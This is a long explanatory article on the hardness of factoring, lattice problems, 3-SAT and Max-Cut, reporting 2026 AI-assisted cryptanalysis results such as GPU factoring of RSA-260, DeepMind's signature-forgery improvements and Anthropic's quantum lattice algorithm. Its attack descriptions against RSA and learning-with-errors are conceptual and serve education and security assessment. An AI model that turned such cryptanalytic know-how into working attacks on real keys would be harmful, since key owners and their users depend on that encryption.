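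This ratio is only a rough estimate. In the full formula, the constant 1.923 has an added term that shrinks towards zero as N grows, and nobody knows the term's exact size at these lengths. If it raised the constant by 0.05 at 2,048 bits and left it unchanged at 862, the ratio would be eight times as large. The formula also ignores memory, although the linear algebra for a 2,048-bit number would need a matrix far bigger than any handled so far. Security ratings give a similar ratio. Cook's *New RSA number factored* puts an 862-bit key at about 74 bits of security, so breaking it is about as hard as guessing a 74-bit password. RSA-2048 is usually rated at 112 bits, which makes the ratio 2³⁸, or about 3 × 10¹¹. This check is not fully independent, because such ratings also come from estimates of how much computation the sieve needs.

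### Two records with AI help

The previous record in the series was set in 2020, when an international team factored the 829-bit RSA-250. SoylentNews reported the team's figure for the computing time, 2,700 years on a single processor core. RSA-260 is about 2.6 times as hard by the formula, so the same software and machines would have needed around 7,000 core-years.

Eric Lu of Cognition, the company that makes the AI coding agent Devin, obtained the factors of RSA-260 on 3 September. According to Root.cz, he started from CADO-NFS, an open-source version of the number field sieve, and moved the heavy parts of the computation to graphics processors (GPUs). Devin agents helped to write and optimise the GPU code, tune the parameters and organise the computation. The sieving produced 8.3 billion distinct relations, and the final matrix had about 656 million rows. Choosing the polynomial took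 643 GPU-days, sieving 3,813 and linear algebra 467, or about 4,900 in all. With many GPUs working at once, the main computation took around two weeks. Lu estimated the equivalent cost at $414,000.

Lu estimated that sieving cost roughly a tenth as much as in the best previously public work. It is unclear how much of this gain is due to AI, because GPUs are well suited to sieving and no one has published a comparison with the same port written by hand. An early Scientific American article said that Lu had seemingly used no AI, though it mentioned conflicting reports from Devin. Anyone can confirm the factorisation itself by dividing RSA-260 by the 130-digit factor that Lu published.

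Later that month, Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, factored RSA-896, a 270-digit (896-bit) number. He used Claude and up to 2,048 high-end GPUs, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026). By the formula, factoring RSA-896 takes about 2.6 times as much work as factoring RSA-260. Weis said the result does not affect RSA-2048.

Multiplying Lu's costs by the ratio of 9 × 10¹⁰ gives about 1.2 trillion GPU-years and about 37 quadrillion dollars for RSA-2048, some 300 times the world's annual economic output. Near 862 bits, cutting the cost of the whole computation tenfold lets the same budget factor numbers about 80 bits longer. Engineers would need eleven such tenfold gains to bring RSA-2048 down to what Lu spent. Coding agents may well find a few more gains, but these would not change how fast the algorithm's running time grows as numbers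 get longer.

### A proved bound that is no faster in practice

Google made a claim about the growth rate in November. The number field sieve's growth rate of L[1/3, 1.923] is a conjecture supported by experience. It rests on the unproved assumption that the numbers in the sieve have only small prime factors about as often as random numbers of the same size. Lenstra and Pomerance proved, without such assumptions, that a different algorithm, which makes random choices, factors any number in an expected time of about L[1/2, 1]. The proved bounds are much weaker for algorithms that make no random choices. *On Factoring and Power Divisor Problems via Rank-3 Lattices* (Gao and Feng, 2025) cites David Harvey's bound of about N^(1/5).

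On 25 November, Google released a 54-page paper with a claimed proof of a running-time bound of L[1/3, 105]. The paper is by Cogentic, a system of AI agents based on Google's Gemini 4 model. Some agents construct proofs, others look for errors in them, and the system keeps the intermediate results that survive. Exame (2026) reports that, according to Google's documentation, people supplied only the initial prompt and the system also completed a formal proof in Lean. Google had not released the Lean files with the paper, so outsiders could not yet check the formal proof or confirm that its statement covers the running time as well as the correctness of the factors. The result also remains unconfirmed because specialists had not yet read the paper.

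If correct, the result is the first improvement since 1992 in the proven bound on the running time of randomized factoring algorithms. The table gives the value of each bound for a 2,048-bit number, ignoring lower-order terms.

| Method | Bound | Status | Steps at 2,048 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying every divisor up to √N | N^(1/2) | Proved | 10³⁰⁸ |
| Harvey, no random choices | N^(1/5) | Proved | 10¹²³ |
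| Lenstra and Pomerance | L[1/2, 1] | Proved | 10⁴⁴ |
| Number field sieve | L[1/3, 1.923] | Conjectured | 10³⁵ |
| Cogentic | L[1/3, 105] | Claimed proof | 10¹⁹²¹ |

At this size, Cogentic's guarantee is far worse than that of trying every divisor. Its bound has a lower exponent than Lenstra and Pomerance's, 1/3 instead of 1/2, but the constant of 105 is so large that the new bound is lower only for numbers above about 60 trillion bits, each of which would take more than seven terabytes to store.

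A bound of this kind is an upper limit on running time, so the algorithm might run much faster than its guarantee, and later work could reduce the constant. A proof of the constant 1.923 for the number field sieve itself would prove that the program always runs as fast as people already believe it does, but it would not make any factorisation faster.

### Forging signatures and sharing the work

An attacker does not always need the factors. The owner of an RSA key signs a message by applying the secret exponent d to it, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. As with decryption, nobody has proved that forging a signature requires factoring N.

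In autumn 2026, researchers at the University of California San Diego and Inria in France showed that breaking RSA can be much easier than factoring the key. Their attack requires temporary access to a device or service that applies the secret exponent to unpadded numbers, which most ordinary uses of RSA do not allow. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* reports that the attack takes about 2⁶⁵ operations for a 1,024-bit key, compared with 2⁸⁰ for factoring, and 2⁹⁰ for a 2,048-bit key, compared with 2¹¹². The team carried out the 1,024-bit attack with the equivalent of about 1,380 core-years, whereas factoring the key would take an estimated 500,000 to 1,000,000. Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) reports that they wrote all the code by hand and used neither AI nor GPUs. One of the researchers,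 Nadia Heninger, thought that using AI and GPUs would almost certainly reduce the computing needed even further.

AI agents at Google DeepMind have since extended this line of work with researchers from San Diego and Inria. An article on the Russian site iXBT, *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды*, describes two results. One concerns the fixed padding that signature schemes add to a message to prevent forgery. Under certain conditions the padding gives no extra protection, and the new method is said to improve on the best known attack for 1,024-bit keys by a factor of 1,600. In an isolated test, it used 3.5 times less processor time, apparently compared with the earlier attack, and less than a thousandth of the computing power needed to factor the key. By the estimates above, that could still mean hundreds of core-years, so the article's own figures don't support the "seconds" in its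 headline.

The other result reduces the computation needed to factor many keys of the same length. Some of the sieving depends mainly on a number's length, so an attacker can do it once and reuse the results for many keys. DeepMind claims that its agents cut the average computation for each additional 1,024-bit key by a factor of 30 compared with earlier techniques. The first key takes no less computation than before, but the saving could matter to an attacker who wants to factor thousands of keys.

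These savings are larger than Lu's and came from changing the problem the attacker has to solve. People found the basic way to avoid factoring, and the agents improved on it. Both of DeepMind's results concern 1,024-bit keys, which current standards have retired, and neither threatens RSA-2048 as people normally use it.

### The rumour of a polynomial-time algorithm

None of this published work comes close to a polynomial-time factoring algorithm. The rumour spread that an AI laboratory had such an algorithm after Scott Aaronson posted a comment on his blog on 24 November. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying he had heard "many, many rumors that one or both labs are sitting on Factoring in P"; the labs are OpenAI and Anthropic. He added that he did not know how much credence to give the rumours. Another iXBT article, *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026), reports that Aaronson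 later struck the comment through and asked people not to cite it as confirmation.

Aaronson withdrew only some of his claims. On 25 November, he wrote that he was "virtually certain", from several reliable sources, that the laboratories had one or more major unpublished results in cryptography. He was much less confident about what the results were, and worried that the details had become garbled in retelling. Two days later, in *Every call*, an imaginary telephone call with a financial journalist, Aaronson (2026) wrote more specifically that the laboratories would soon release a major theoretical result in code-breaking that "will not lead to imminent danger" for any system in use. He had also heard rumours of results that would be dangerous if real, but had no specific information about them.

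On 28 November, a social media post turned the rumour into a claim that one of the laboratories had cracked RSA-2048, and on 29 November Elon Musk replied that he had heard this from a few people. The next day, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency said its experts were reviewing the matter. The Block's *Cryptographer says forthcoming Anthropic result does not appear to affect Bitcoin* (2026) reports that the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had obtained a copy of Anthropic's forthcoming paper, said publicly that it was not about RSA. Anthropic released the paper the same day. It concerns lattice problems, and its attacks would need an enormous quantum computer.

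The paper fits Aaronson's description of a theoretical result with no immediate danger, so he was probably right about that part, but it does not support the claim about factoring. As of early December, no laboratory had published a polynomial-time factoring algorithm or announced that it had one. A laboratory with a practical method could prove it without revealing how it works by publishing the factors of RSA-2048, one of the old challenge numbers, but nobody has done so. This is weak evidence against a secret practical method, because a laboratory might keep quiet while others replace their encryption. It is almost no evidence against an algorithm that is polynomial but too slow to use.

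Aaronson took the remaining rumours seriously because earlier rumours about mathematical results at the laboratories had turned out to be true, and because he thought it would be astonishing luck if every current encryption system survived the new AI mathematicians. There is also a precedent from before AI. In 2013, mathematicians found a quasi-polynomial algorithm for discrete logarithms, the problem of recovering an exponent from a power, in certain finite fields where the best earlier methods were relatives of the number field sieve. Nobody has transferred the idea to factoring, but it shows that running times like the number field sieve's can suddenly improve a great deal.

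### When polynomial time is still too slow

As the earlier n¹⁰ example showed, a polynomial algorithm can be too slow to threaten current keys. At 2,048 bits, an algorithm that took n¹¹ steps would be slower than the number field sieve. If it took n⁷ steps, a machine performing 10¹⁸ operations a second could finish in under two days, but if each step required a million operations, the same machine would need nearly 5,000 years. The algorithm could also need too much memory, or have steps that must run one after another, which extra machines would not speed up.

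The fast primality test of 2002 shows how this can turn out. Its first proved running-time bound was about n¹², which other mathematicians reduced to about n⁶ within a few years. Software that generates RSA keys still uses older randomised tests because they are much faster.

Even an unusable polynomial-time factoring algorithm would weaken RSA in the long term, because longer keys would no longer give their owner such a large advantage over an attacker. Doubling a key from 2,048 to 4,096 bits makes decryption about 8 times slower. It multiplies the attacker's work by about 8 × 10¹¹ under the number field sieve's formula, but by only 128 if the attacker has an algorithm that factors an n-bit number in n⁷ steps. Forcing that attacker to take 2¹¹² steps would require a 65,536-bit key, and decryption would take about 33,000 times as long as with RSA-2048.

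## Lattice problems: when the approximation is itself the hard problem

Governments and companies have begun to replace RSA because a large enough quantum computer running Shor's algorithm would break it. The leading replacements are based on lattices, the grids of points that Coppersmith's method uses to complete a partly known factor. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two lattice standards in 2024, ML-KEM for agreeing on encryption keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Signal, iMessage and most web browsers already support ML-KEM (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*).

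An attacker needs only an approximate solution to a lattice problem to break lattice encryption, whereas a number near a prime factor is almost no help in breaking RSA. If every hard problem had a fairly good approximation that took little compute to find, lattice encryption would be insecure.

### Short vectors in two dimensions

Adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of the vectors (12, 17) and (7, 11) gives a regular grid of points, called a lattice. The two vectors are a basis of the lattice, which has many other bases. One consists of (3, 1) and (−1, 4), which are much shorter. The vector (3, 1) is in the lattice because it equals twice (12, 17) minus three times (7, 11).

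The shortest vector problem is to find the shortest non-zero vector in a lattice, given any basis. In this lattice the answer is (3, 1). In two dimensions there is an easy method, which is to keep subtracting multiples of the shorter vector from the longer one:

- (12, 17) − 2 × (7, 11) = (−2, −5)
- (7, 11) + 2 × (−2, −5) = (3, 1)
- (−2, −5) + (3, 1) = (1, −4)

No further subtraction shortens either vector, so the method stops.

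The closest vector problem is to find the lattice point nearest to a given target. For example, the target (10, 11) is about 3.92 × (3, 1) + 1.77 × (−1, 4) in the short basis. Rounding to 4 and 2 gives (10, 12), which is the nearest lattice point. Rounding the same way with the long basis gives (15, 18), more than eight units from the target. Anyone with a fairly short basis can solve the problem for targets near the lattice, even if the basis isn't the shortest possible. In hundreds of dimensions, nobody knows a fast way to turn a long basis into one that is short enough.

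### Encryption with noisy equations

In 2005, Oded Regev introduced learning with errors, the problem behind most lattice encryption. The task is to recover secret numbers from linear equations whose results are slightly wrong. Suppose the secret numbers are 23 and 58, and all arithmetic is modulo 101, so only remainders after division by 101 count. The owner of the key publishes equations like these, but keeps the exact results secret.

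| Multipliers of the secret numbers | Exact result | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| 14 and 7 | 21 | 22 |
| 5 and 60 | 60 | 59 |
| 33 and 2 | 67 | 68 |

Two equations would be enough to find the secret if their results were exact. Ordinary elimination fails on the published equations because it multiplies the errors in their results until the answer can't be recovered.

To encrypt a bit, a sender adds up some of the equations. Adding the first and third gives multipliers 47 and 9 with result 90. The sender transmits these numbers unchanged for a 0, but for a 1 adds 50, about half of 101, to the result, which becomes 39 modulo 101. The owner calculates that the exact result for 47 and 9 is 88. Subtracting 88 from 39 gives 52 modulo 101, which is close to 50, so the bit is 1. For a 0, the difference would have been 2.

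An attacker can look for a combination of equations in which the secret numbers cancel. Adding −1 times the first equation, 2 times the second and −6 times the third makes both multipliers divisible by 101. The same combination of the published results is −9, which comes only from the errors. Random numbers in place of the published results could have given any total from −50 to 50, so a small total suggests the hidden structure. If the attacker includes an encrypted bit in the combination, with an odd multiplier, the total is close to 0 if the bit is 0 and close to 50 if it is 1.

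The combination 50, 1, −3 also cancels the secret numbers, but it multiplies the first error by 50. The errors then total 46, which doesn't help the attacker because errors this large can land anywhere in the range. The combinations that cancel the secret form a lattice, and the attacker needs a short vector in it. The vector doesn't have to be the shortest, as long as the combined errors stay well below the modulus.

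A real key has far more unknowns. ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of the standard, has 512 secret numbers, a modulus of 3,329 and errors of at most 3 in either direction.

### How difficulty depends on the factor

The table shows what researchers know about approximating the shortest vector in an n-dimensional lattice, or just its length, within various ratios. It draws on Bennett's *The Complexity of the Shortest Vector Problem* (2022) and on remarks by the lattice cryptographer Chris Peikert in *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* (2026), an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever.

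| Ratio | Value at n = 1,000 | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Any constant | 10, for example | No polynomial-time algorithm, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for all of NP |
| √n | 32 | Not NP-hard, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses |
| n to n² | 1,000 to 1,000,000 | Range used in cryptography; all known algorithms are slow |
| 2^((n−1)/2) | 10¹⁵⁰ | LLL achieves it in polynomial time |

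LLL, which Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published in 1982, extends the two-dimensional method. It applies the subtract-and-swap step to neighbouring vectors in the basis, after removing their components along earlier vectors. Each swap shrinks a certain product of lengths by a fixed factor, so the number of swaps is polynomial. LLL usually does much better than its guarantee, but its error still grows exponentially with the dimension. Coppersmith's method can use LLL because the vectors the method needs are short by a wide margin.

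Attackers can get shorter vectors by spending more time. They split the basis into blocks and solve the shortest vector problem almost exactly within each one. Larger blocks give better vectors, but the running time grows exponentially with the block size. Bennett gives about 2^(0.292n) steps for sieving, the fastest practical method in n dimensions, and 2^(0.265n) on a quantum computer. Sieving collects an enormous number of lattice vectors and subtracts pairs that are close together.

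When the approximation ratio is about √n or larger, short certificates exist for both "yes" and "no" answers to whether a lattice has a short vector. Theorists don't expect the problem to be NP-hard at these ratios for this reason, which also applies to factoring. Cryptography uses only ratios in this range, so even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that lattice encryption is secure.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* narrowed the gap between the two regions for the closest vector problem, with a claimed proof that approximating it within a factor of n^(1/400) is NP-hard. The best earlier result, from 2003, covered only factors that grow more slowly than any fixed power of n. The AI system translated 3-SAT formulas into closest vector instances using Reed–Solomon codes, which represent data as the values of low-degree polynomials, any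 two of which agree at only a few points. In the resulting instances, the target is near the lattice if the formula has a solution and much farther away if it doesn't.

The factor n^(1/400) grows so slowly that it reaches 2 only when n is above 10¹²⁰. But Peikert recounts that people prompting AI models raised the exponent to 1/28, then to 1/8, and within days to any value below 1/2. *Hardness of Euclidean Closest Vector within n^{1/2-ε} and Binary Nearest Codeword* (Song, 2026), a preprint, states this last bound. It is nearly the best possible, because both yes and no answers have short certificates when the approximation factor is a constant times √n. OpenAI's proof has a Lean certificate, but people must still confirm that the formal statement matches the paper.

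Peikert found OpenAI's proof elegant and highly original, and says he would not have expected the result even to be true. He says cryptography is "not in this regime at all". He thinks the result should make people slightly more confident that approximating within ratios such as n is hard too, but calls this "kind of a vibes thing".

### From the hardest lattices to typical keys

The multiplication trick for RSA relates typical messages to the hardest ones, but only under a single key. Regev proved a much broader result for learning with errors. A fast algorithm for typical instances would give a fast quantum algorithm that approximates the length of the shortest vector in every lattice to within a polynomial factor.

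The proof starts with an arbitrary lattice and uses LLL to pick random lattice points from a wide, bell-shaped cloud around the origin. It uses these points to find the point of a companion lattice, called the dual, that is closest to a target near the dual. Each sampled point gives one noisy equation, in which the secret numbers are the coordinates of the closest dual point. The multipliers are the sampled point's coordinates in the original basis, modulo q, and they are practically random because the cloud is so wide. The result is the sampled point multiplied by the target, and it is slightly wrong because the target is slightly off the dual lattice. These equations look like a typical instance of learning with errors, so the assumed algorithm can solve them.

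Regev showed that a quantum computer can use this ability to produce a narrower cloud of points in the original lattice. The narrower cloud gives equations that work for targets farther from the dual lattice, so the computer can narrow the cloud again. After polynomially many rounds, the points in the cloud are short vectors. Peikert and others later removed the quantum step for some versions of the problem.

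The theorem is good evidence that learning with errors has no weakness beyond those of lattices in general, but it guarantees little about a particular key size. Peikert points out that such reductions increase the dimension, perhaps from n to 10n, and somewhat worsen the approximation ratio. ML-KEM's errors are also smaller than the theorem requires. Its equations are more structured too, and the corresponding theorems for them start from the hardest structured lattices, which could be easier than lattices in general.

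### Networks trained to recover secrets

Neural networks are a natural thing to try on learning with errors, because it is a learning problem. In 2022, researchers at Meta and their academic collaborators introduced an attack called SALSA. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the noisy result from the multipliers. Once it predicted better than chance, they fed it specially chosen multipliers and worked out the secret from how its output changed.

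The first version worked in up to 128 dimensions, on secrets with three or four ones and the rest zeros. A 2023 version called PICANTE reached 350 dimensions and secrets with up to 60 ones. Its main improvement was to run lattice reduction, the family of methods that includes LLL, on the equations before training. Later versions handled a few other kinds of secret, and in 2024 the attack reached 1,024 dimensions, again for secrets that were mostly zeros.

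Later in 2024, members of the group compared SALSA with conventional attacks, using ML-KEM's dimensions but unusually sparse secrets. SALSA and a method called Cool and Cruel recovered secrets with 9 to 11 non-zero entries in 28 to 36 hours, while a standard lattice attack recovered none in more than 1,100 hours. Cool and Cruel uses no neural network, so the network wasn't essential even where SALSA worked. It exploits a pattern in the equations after lattice reduction, which leaves only some of the secret entries hard to find. It guesses those and recovers the rest with simple statistics. A normal ML-KEM-512 secret has about 350 non-zero entries out of 512, far more than either method can handle.

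Conventional attacks have also set records on reduced problems. Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University (XJTLU) announced in January 2026 that its researchers had solved a public shortest vector challenge in 210 dimensions. In March, according to XJTLU, they solved Kyber-256-k1, a cut-down version of ML-KEM, using 16 consumer GPUs for a computation equivalent to 15 months on one GPU. An attack on ML-KEM-512 requires a block size of roughly 400, and by the sieving formula, increasing the block size from 210 to 400 multiplies the work by about 2⁵⁵.

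### AI-found attacks on lattices

In 2026, AI systems made more progress on lattice problems by finding ordinary algorithms than they had as learned solvers. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme not in production use. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that finding an extra symmetry of HAWK's lattice would roughly halve the dimension of the attacker's problem. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's model, Claude Mythos Preview, found the symmetry. Sieving takes time exponential in the dimension, so halving the dimension reduces the running time to roughly its square root.

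In August, three papers that appeared within days of each other lowered the proven running time for the exact shortest vector problem from about 2ⁿ to about 2^(0.7n). Peikert thinks AI was clearly a force multiplier, and some of the papers acknowledge its help. The result doesn't affect security estimates, which already assume attackers use much faster sieving methods that nobody has fully proved correct.

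*A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026), an unrefereed preprint, gives an algorithm for some versions of learning with errors. The exponent in its running time grows like n/ln ln n instead of n. At n = 512, ln ln n is only about 1.8, so constant factors could easily cancel the gain. Hu's analysis also does not directly apply to ML-KEM.

Claims about quantum attacks are harder to check because nobody can run the algorithm. That summer, Daniel Simon claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems that would have broken nearly all lattice encryption. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that by 15 August, three researchers had shown that the algorithm itself could not work, so the proof could not be repaired.

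### Anthropic's quantum algorithm

The Anthropic papers that people had expected to be about RSA appeared on 30 November. The main one describes a quantum algorithm that an unreleased Claude model found for certain structured lattices.

Structure makes encryption more efficient. In ML-KEM, the multipliers come in square blocks of 256 rows and 256 columns. Each row is the previous one shifted by one place, with the sign changed on the entry that wraps around, so 256 numbers determine all 65,536 entries. Cryptographers call the size of a block the degree, n, and the number of components the rank, k. ML-KEM-512 has degree 256 and rank 2. Its public key takes 800 bytes, while the smallest public key in FrodoKEM, a similar scheme without this structure, takes 9,616.

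Before publishing, Anthropic gave the results to outside cryptographers, some of whom formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as n^(poly(k) · log n), where poly(k) is a polynomial in the rank. This is quasi-polynomial if the rank is fixed and the degree grows, whereas the best earlier attacks were exponential or nearly so. CIRG distinguishes the algorithm from recent attacks based on OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. Those attacks run on ordinary computers and are only slightly subexponential.

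CIRG estimates that even for the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the new attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, under assumptions that favour the attacker. With every constant set to 1, the formula would give an alarmingly low 256⁸ = 2⁶⁴ steps for degree 256, so the constants and the dependence on rank must multiply the exponent by more than 15. Estimates for earlier attacks on ML-KEM-512 range from about 2¹²⁰ to 2¹⁵⁰ steps, depending on how one counts. CIRG calls the new attack "galactic", a term for algorithms that beat their rivals only on inputs too large to occur in practice.

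The rank matters because ML-KEM increases security by raising it from 2 to 3 or 4 while keeping the degree at 256. The algorithm's running time is exponential in a polynomial of the rank, so the speedup applies to enlarging keys by raising the degree, which ML-KEM and ML-DSA don't do. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Aaronson, who thinks the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether someone can make the running time grow more slowly with rank.

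CIRG expects improvements in the near future, but doesn't know whether they will make the standards easier to break. The Ethereum researcher Justin Drake wrote on X that "history points to large constants melting", according to The Block. But the large number here is in the exponent, which would have to fall from over 1,000 to about 150 just to match attacks that are already impractical. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT said in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that the attack would matter only in a world with quantum computers at least as large as the Earth.

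Anthropic published a Lean formalisation of the main claims, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*. Outside experts had had access to the results for only two weeks, and CIRG still describes the algorithm as a claim. The formalisation doesn't replace a careful reading of what the theorem assumes about the lattice and how it counts quantum operations.

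MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* also describes three companion papers that Anthropic released on how solving one lattice problem helps to solve another and on how well existing techniques work. CIRG says these papers strengthen the theoretical foundation for encryption based on unstructured lattices. Anthropic also reported no improvement in quantum attacks on unstructured lattices, or in attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, structured or unstructured. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence that unstructured systems are secure against quantum computers. A failed search is stronger evidence if it was thorough, and CIRG has asked the laboratories to publish what they tried and how much effort they spent.

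CIRG recommends that organisations keep moving to the new standards, because a far smaller quantum computer could break the older systems. It advises them to choose the highest security level they can support and to consider hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. It also wants NIST to standardise more alternatives, even if they are less efficient.

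US agencies and a group of technology companies issued their own warnings on 2 December, urging a faster move to post-quantum encryption, the main forms of which are based on lattices. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, attributes the warnings to separate, unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic. Outside researchers cannot assess those findings yet.

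## Maximum cut and 3-SAT: problems with a proven limit on approximation

The NP-hardness proofs for lattice problems only cover approximation ratios smaller than those that cryptography uses. For 3-SAT, theorists know the exact limit. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can give a better guarantee than a very simple one already does. The corresponding limit for maximum cut, a problem about dividing a network in two, depended for two decades on an unproved conjecture. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-produced proof of that conjecture with a Lean certificate, but few people, if any, understand it.

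### Seven eighths of the clauses

Each clause of a 3-SAT formula, such as "x or not-y or z", contains three different variables. In the maximisation version, Max-3-SAT, the aim is to satisfy as many clauses as possible, even if no assignment satisfies them all.

A clause fails only if all three of its parts are false. If someone sets every variable by tossing a coin, each clause fails with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. A random assignment therefore satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, for any formula.

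A particular series of coin tosses might do worse, but a method that goes back to David Johnson in 1974 avoids randomness. It sets the variables one at a time. For each variable, it calculates how many clauses would be true on average if the remaining variables were set at random, first with this variable true and then with it false, and keeps the value with the higher average. The average starts at 7/8 of the clauses and never falls, so the final assignment satisfies at least that many.

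In 1997, Johan Håstad proved that for every ε > 0 it is NP-hard to distinguish 3-SAT formulas that can be completely satisfied from those in which no assignment satisfies more than 7/8 + ε of the clauses. Finding an assignment that satisfies 88 per cent of the clauses is therefore NP-hard, even when the formula is known to be satisfiable.

### From a small error to a large gap

The usual proof that 3-SAT is NP-hard does not show whether it is hard to approximate. The proof translates a yes-or-no question about a computation into a formula whose clauses check the computation step by step. When the answer is no, an assignment can still describe a computation that is correct except at one step, and so satisfy all but a few of a million clauses. An algorithm that satisfied 99.9 per cent of the clauses therefore could not distinguish a yes from a no.

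A gap reduction is a translation that avoids this weakness. If the answer is yes, the resulting formula is fully satisfiable, and if the answer is no, every assignment violates at least a fixed share of the clauses. The PCP theorem of the early 1990s gave the first gap reduction for Max-3-SAT. Nine researchers shared the 2001 Gödel Prize for the work behind it (Sarkar 2022, *Unique Games*).

PCP stands for "probabilistically checkable proof". By the theorem, one can rewrite the certificate for any problem in NP so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of bits at random places, however long the certificate is. The checker always accepts a correct certificate. If the answer is no, it rejects every supposed certificate at least half the time. Theorists turn these checks into a formula by treating each bit of the certificate as a variable and writing each possible check as a few clauses.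 When the answer is no, at least half the checks fail whatever the bits are, so a fixed share of the clauses fails too.

Irit Dinur later found a simpler proof, which starts from a translation where as few as one constraint may fail and increases the share of failing constraints in rounds. The variables are the points of a well-connected network, with a constraint along each edge. In each round, every point gets a longer label that also gives values for all points within a few steps. Each new constraint covers a short random walk through the network and requires the labels at the two ends to satisfy the old constraints along the way. A walk of several steps is several times as likely as a single edge to meet a violated constraint, so the failing share grows. A further step replaces the long labels with short ones.

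Each round multiplies the size of the instance by a constant and at least doubles the failing share, until that share reaches a fixed level. About 20 rounds are enough for an instance that starts with one failure in a million. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the instance's size, so the final instance is polynomial in the size of the original.

The PCP theorem alone gives a very small gap. To reach 7/8, Håstad designed a checker that reads three bits and tests whether an odd number of them are true (or an even number, depending on the places it chose). If the answer is yes, some certificate passes nearly all the tests. If it is no, none passes noticeably more than half, which is what random bits would do. The test "an odd number of x, y and z are true" can then become four clauses:

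- x or y or z
- x or not-y or not-z
- not-x or y or not-z
- not-x or not-y or z

An assignment that passes the test satisfies all four clauses, and an assignment that fails it violates exactly one of them. If half the tests fail, one eighth of the clauses are violated. Theorists call such a replacement for a constraint a gadget. This argument still leaves a few violated clauses in the "yes" case, so Håstad needed a separate, harder proof for formulas that are fully satisfiable.

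A fast algorithm that guaranteed 90 per cent of the best possible number of satisfied clauses could be used to solve every problem in NP exactly. One would translate an instance of the problem with Håstad's reduction, setting ε to 0.005, then run the algorithm and count the clauses it satisfies. If the answer to the instance is yes, some assignment satisfies every clause, so the algorithm satisfies at least 90 per cent of them. If the answer is no, no assignment satisfies more than 88 per cent.

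If trained networks of polynomial size could guarantee 90 per cent on every instance of Max-3-SAT, small circuits could solve NP-hard problems exactly, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse by the Karp–Lipton theorem. The same is true of any guarantee above 7/8, so the limit on training applies to these approximations as well as to exact solutions.

Håstad's theorem leaves open how far above polynomial the running time must be. Many theorists used to take the exponential time hypothesis as a guide to this, and OpenAI claims to have refuted it. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that the algorithm behind the claim counts the satisfying assignments of a 3-SAT formula exactly, using only polynomial memory. The algorithm does not conflict with Håstad's theorem, because its running time is more than polynomial.

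### The Goemans–Williamson algorithm

A teacher wants to split a class into two groups that separate as many pairs of quarrelling children as possible. This is an example of the maximum cut problem, or Max-Cut. The children are the points of a network, and an edge joins each quarrelling pair. An edge is "cut" if its ends are in different groups. Max-Cut is NP-hard.

Assigning each child to one of the two groups by coin toss cuts half the edges on average, and for almost twenty years nobody could guarantee a ratio noticeably better than 1/2. In 1994, Michel Goemans and David Williamson found an algorithm that guarantees 0.878.

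Their algorithm first writes the problem as arithmetic. Each point i gets a number xᵢ, which is 1 if the point is in the first group and −1 if it is in the second. The quantity (1 − xᵢxⱼ)/2 is 1 if the edge between i and j is cut and 0 otherwise, so the aim is to maximize the sum of this quantity over all edges.

The algorithm then solves an easier problem, called a relaxation. It replaces each number with a vector of length 1, which can point in any direction in a space with as many dimensions as the network has points. If the vectors at the two ends of an edge are at an angle θ, the product xᵢxⱼ becomes cos θ, and the edge contributes (1 − cos θ)/2, which is largest when the vectors point in opposite directions. A method called semidefinite programming finds an almost optimal arrangement of the vectors in polynomial time. Every ordinary split corresponds to an arrangement in which all the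 vectors lie along one line, so the relaxation's best value is at least as large as the best cut.

Finally, the algorithm chooses a random hyperplane through the origin (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) and separates the points into two groups by which side their vectors lie on. Two vectors at an angle θ end up on different sides with probability θ/180°. The table compares this probability with the edge's contribution to the relaxation.

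| Angle between the vectors | Contribution to the relaxation | Probability that the edge is cut | Probability divided by contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 120° | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.889 |
| 133.6° | 0.845 | 0.742 | 0.878 |
| 144° | 0.905 | 0.800 | 0.884 |
| 180° | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last column is lowest at about 133.6°, where it is slightly above 0.878. Adding up all the edges therefore gives an expected cut of at least 0.878 times the value of the relaxation, and so at least 0.878 times the best cut.

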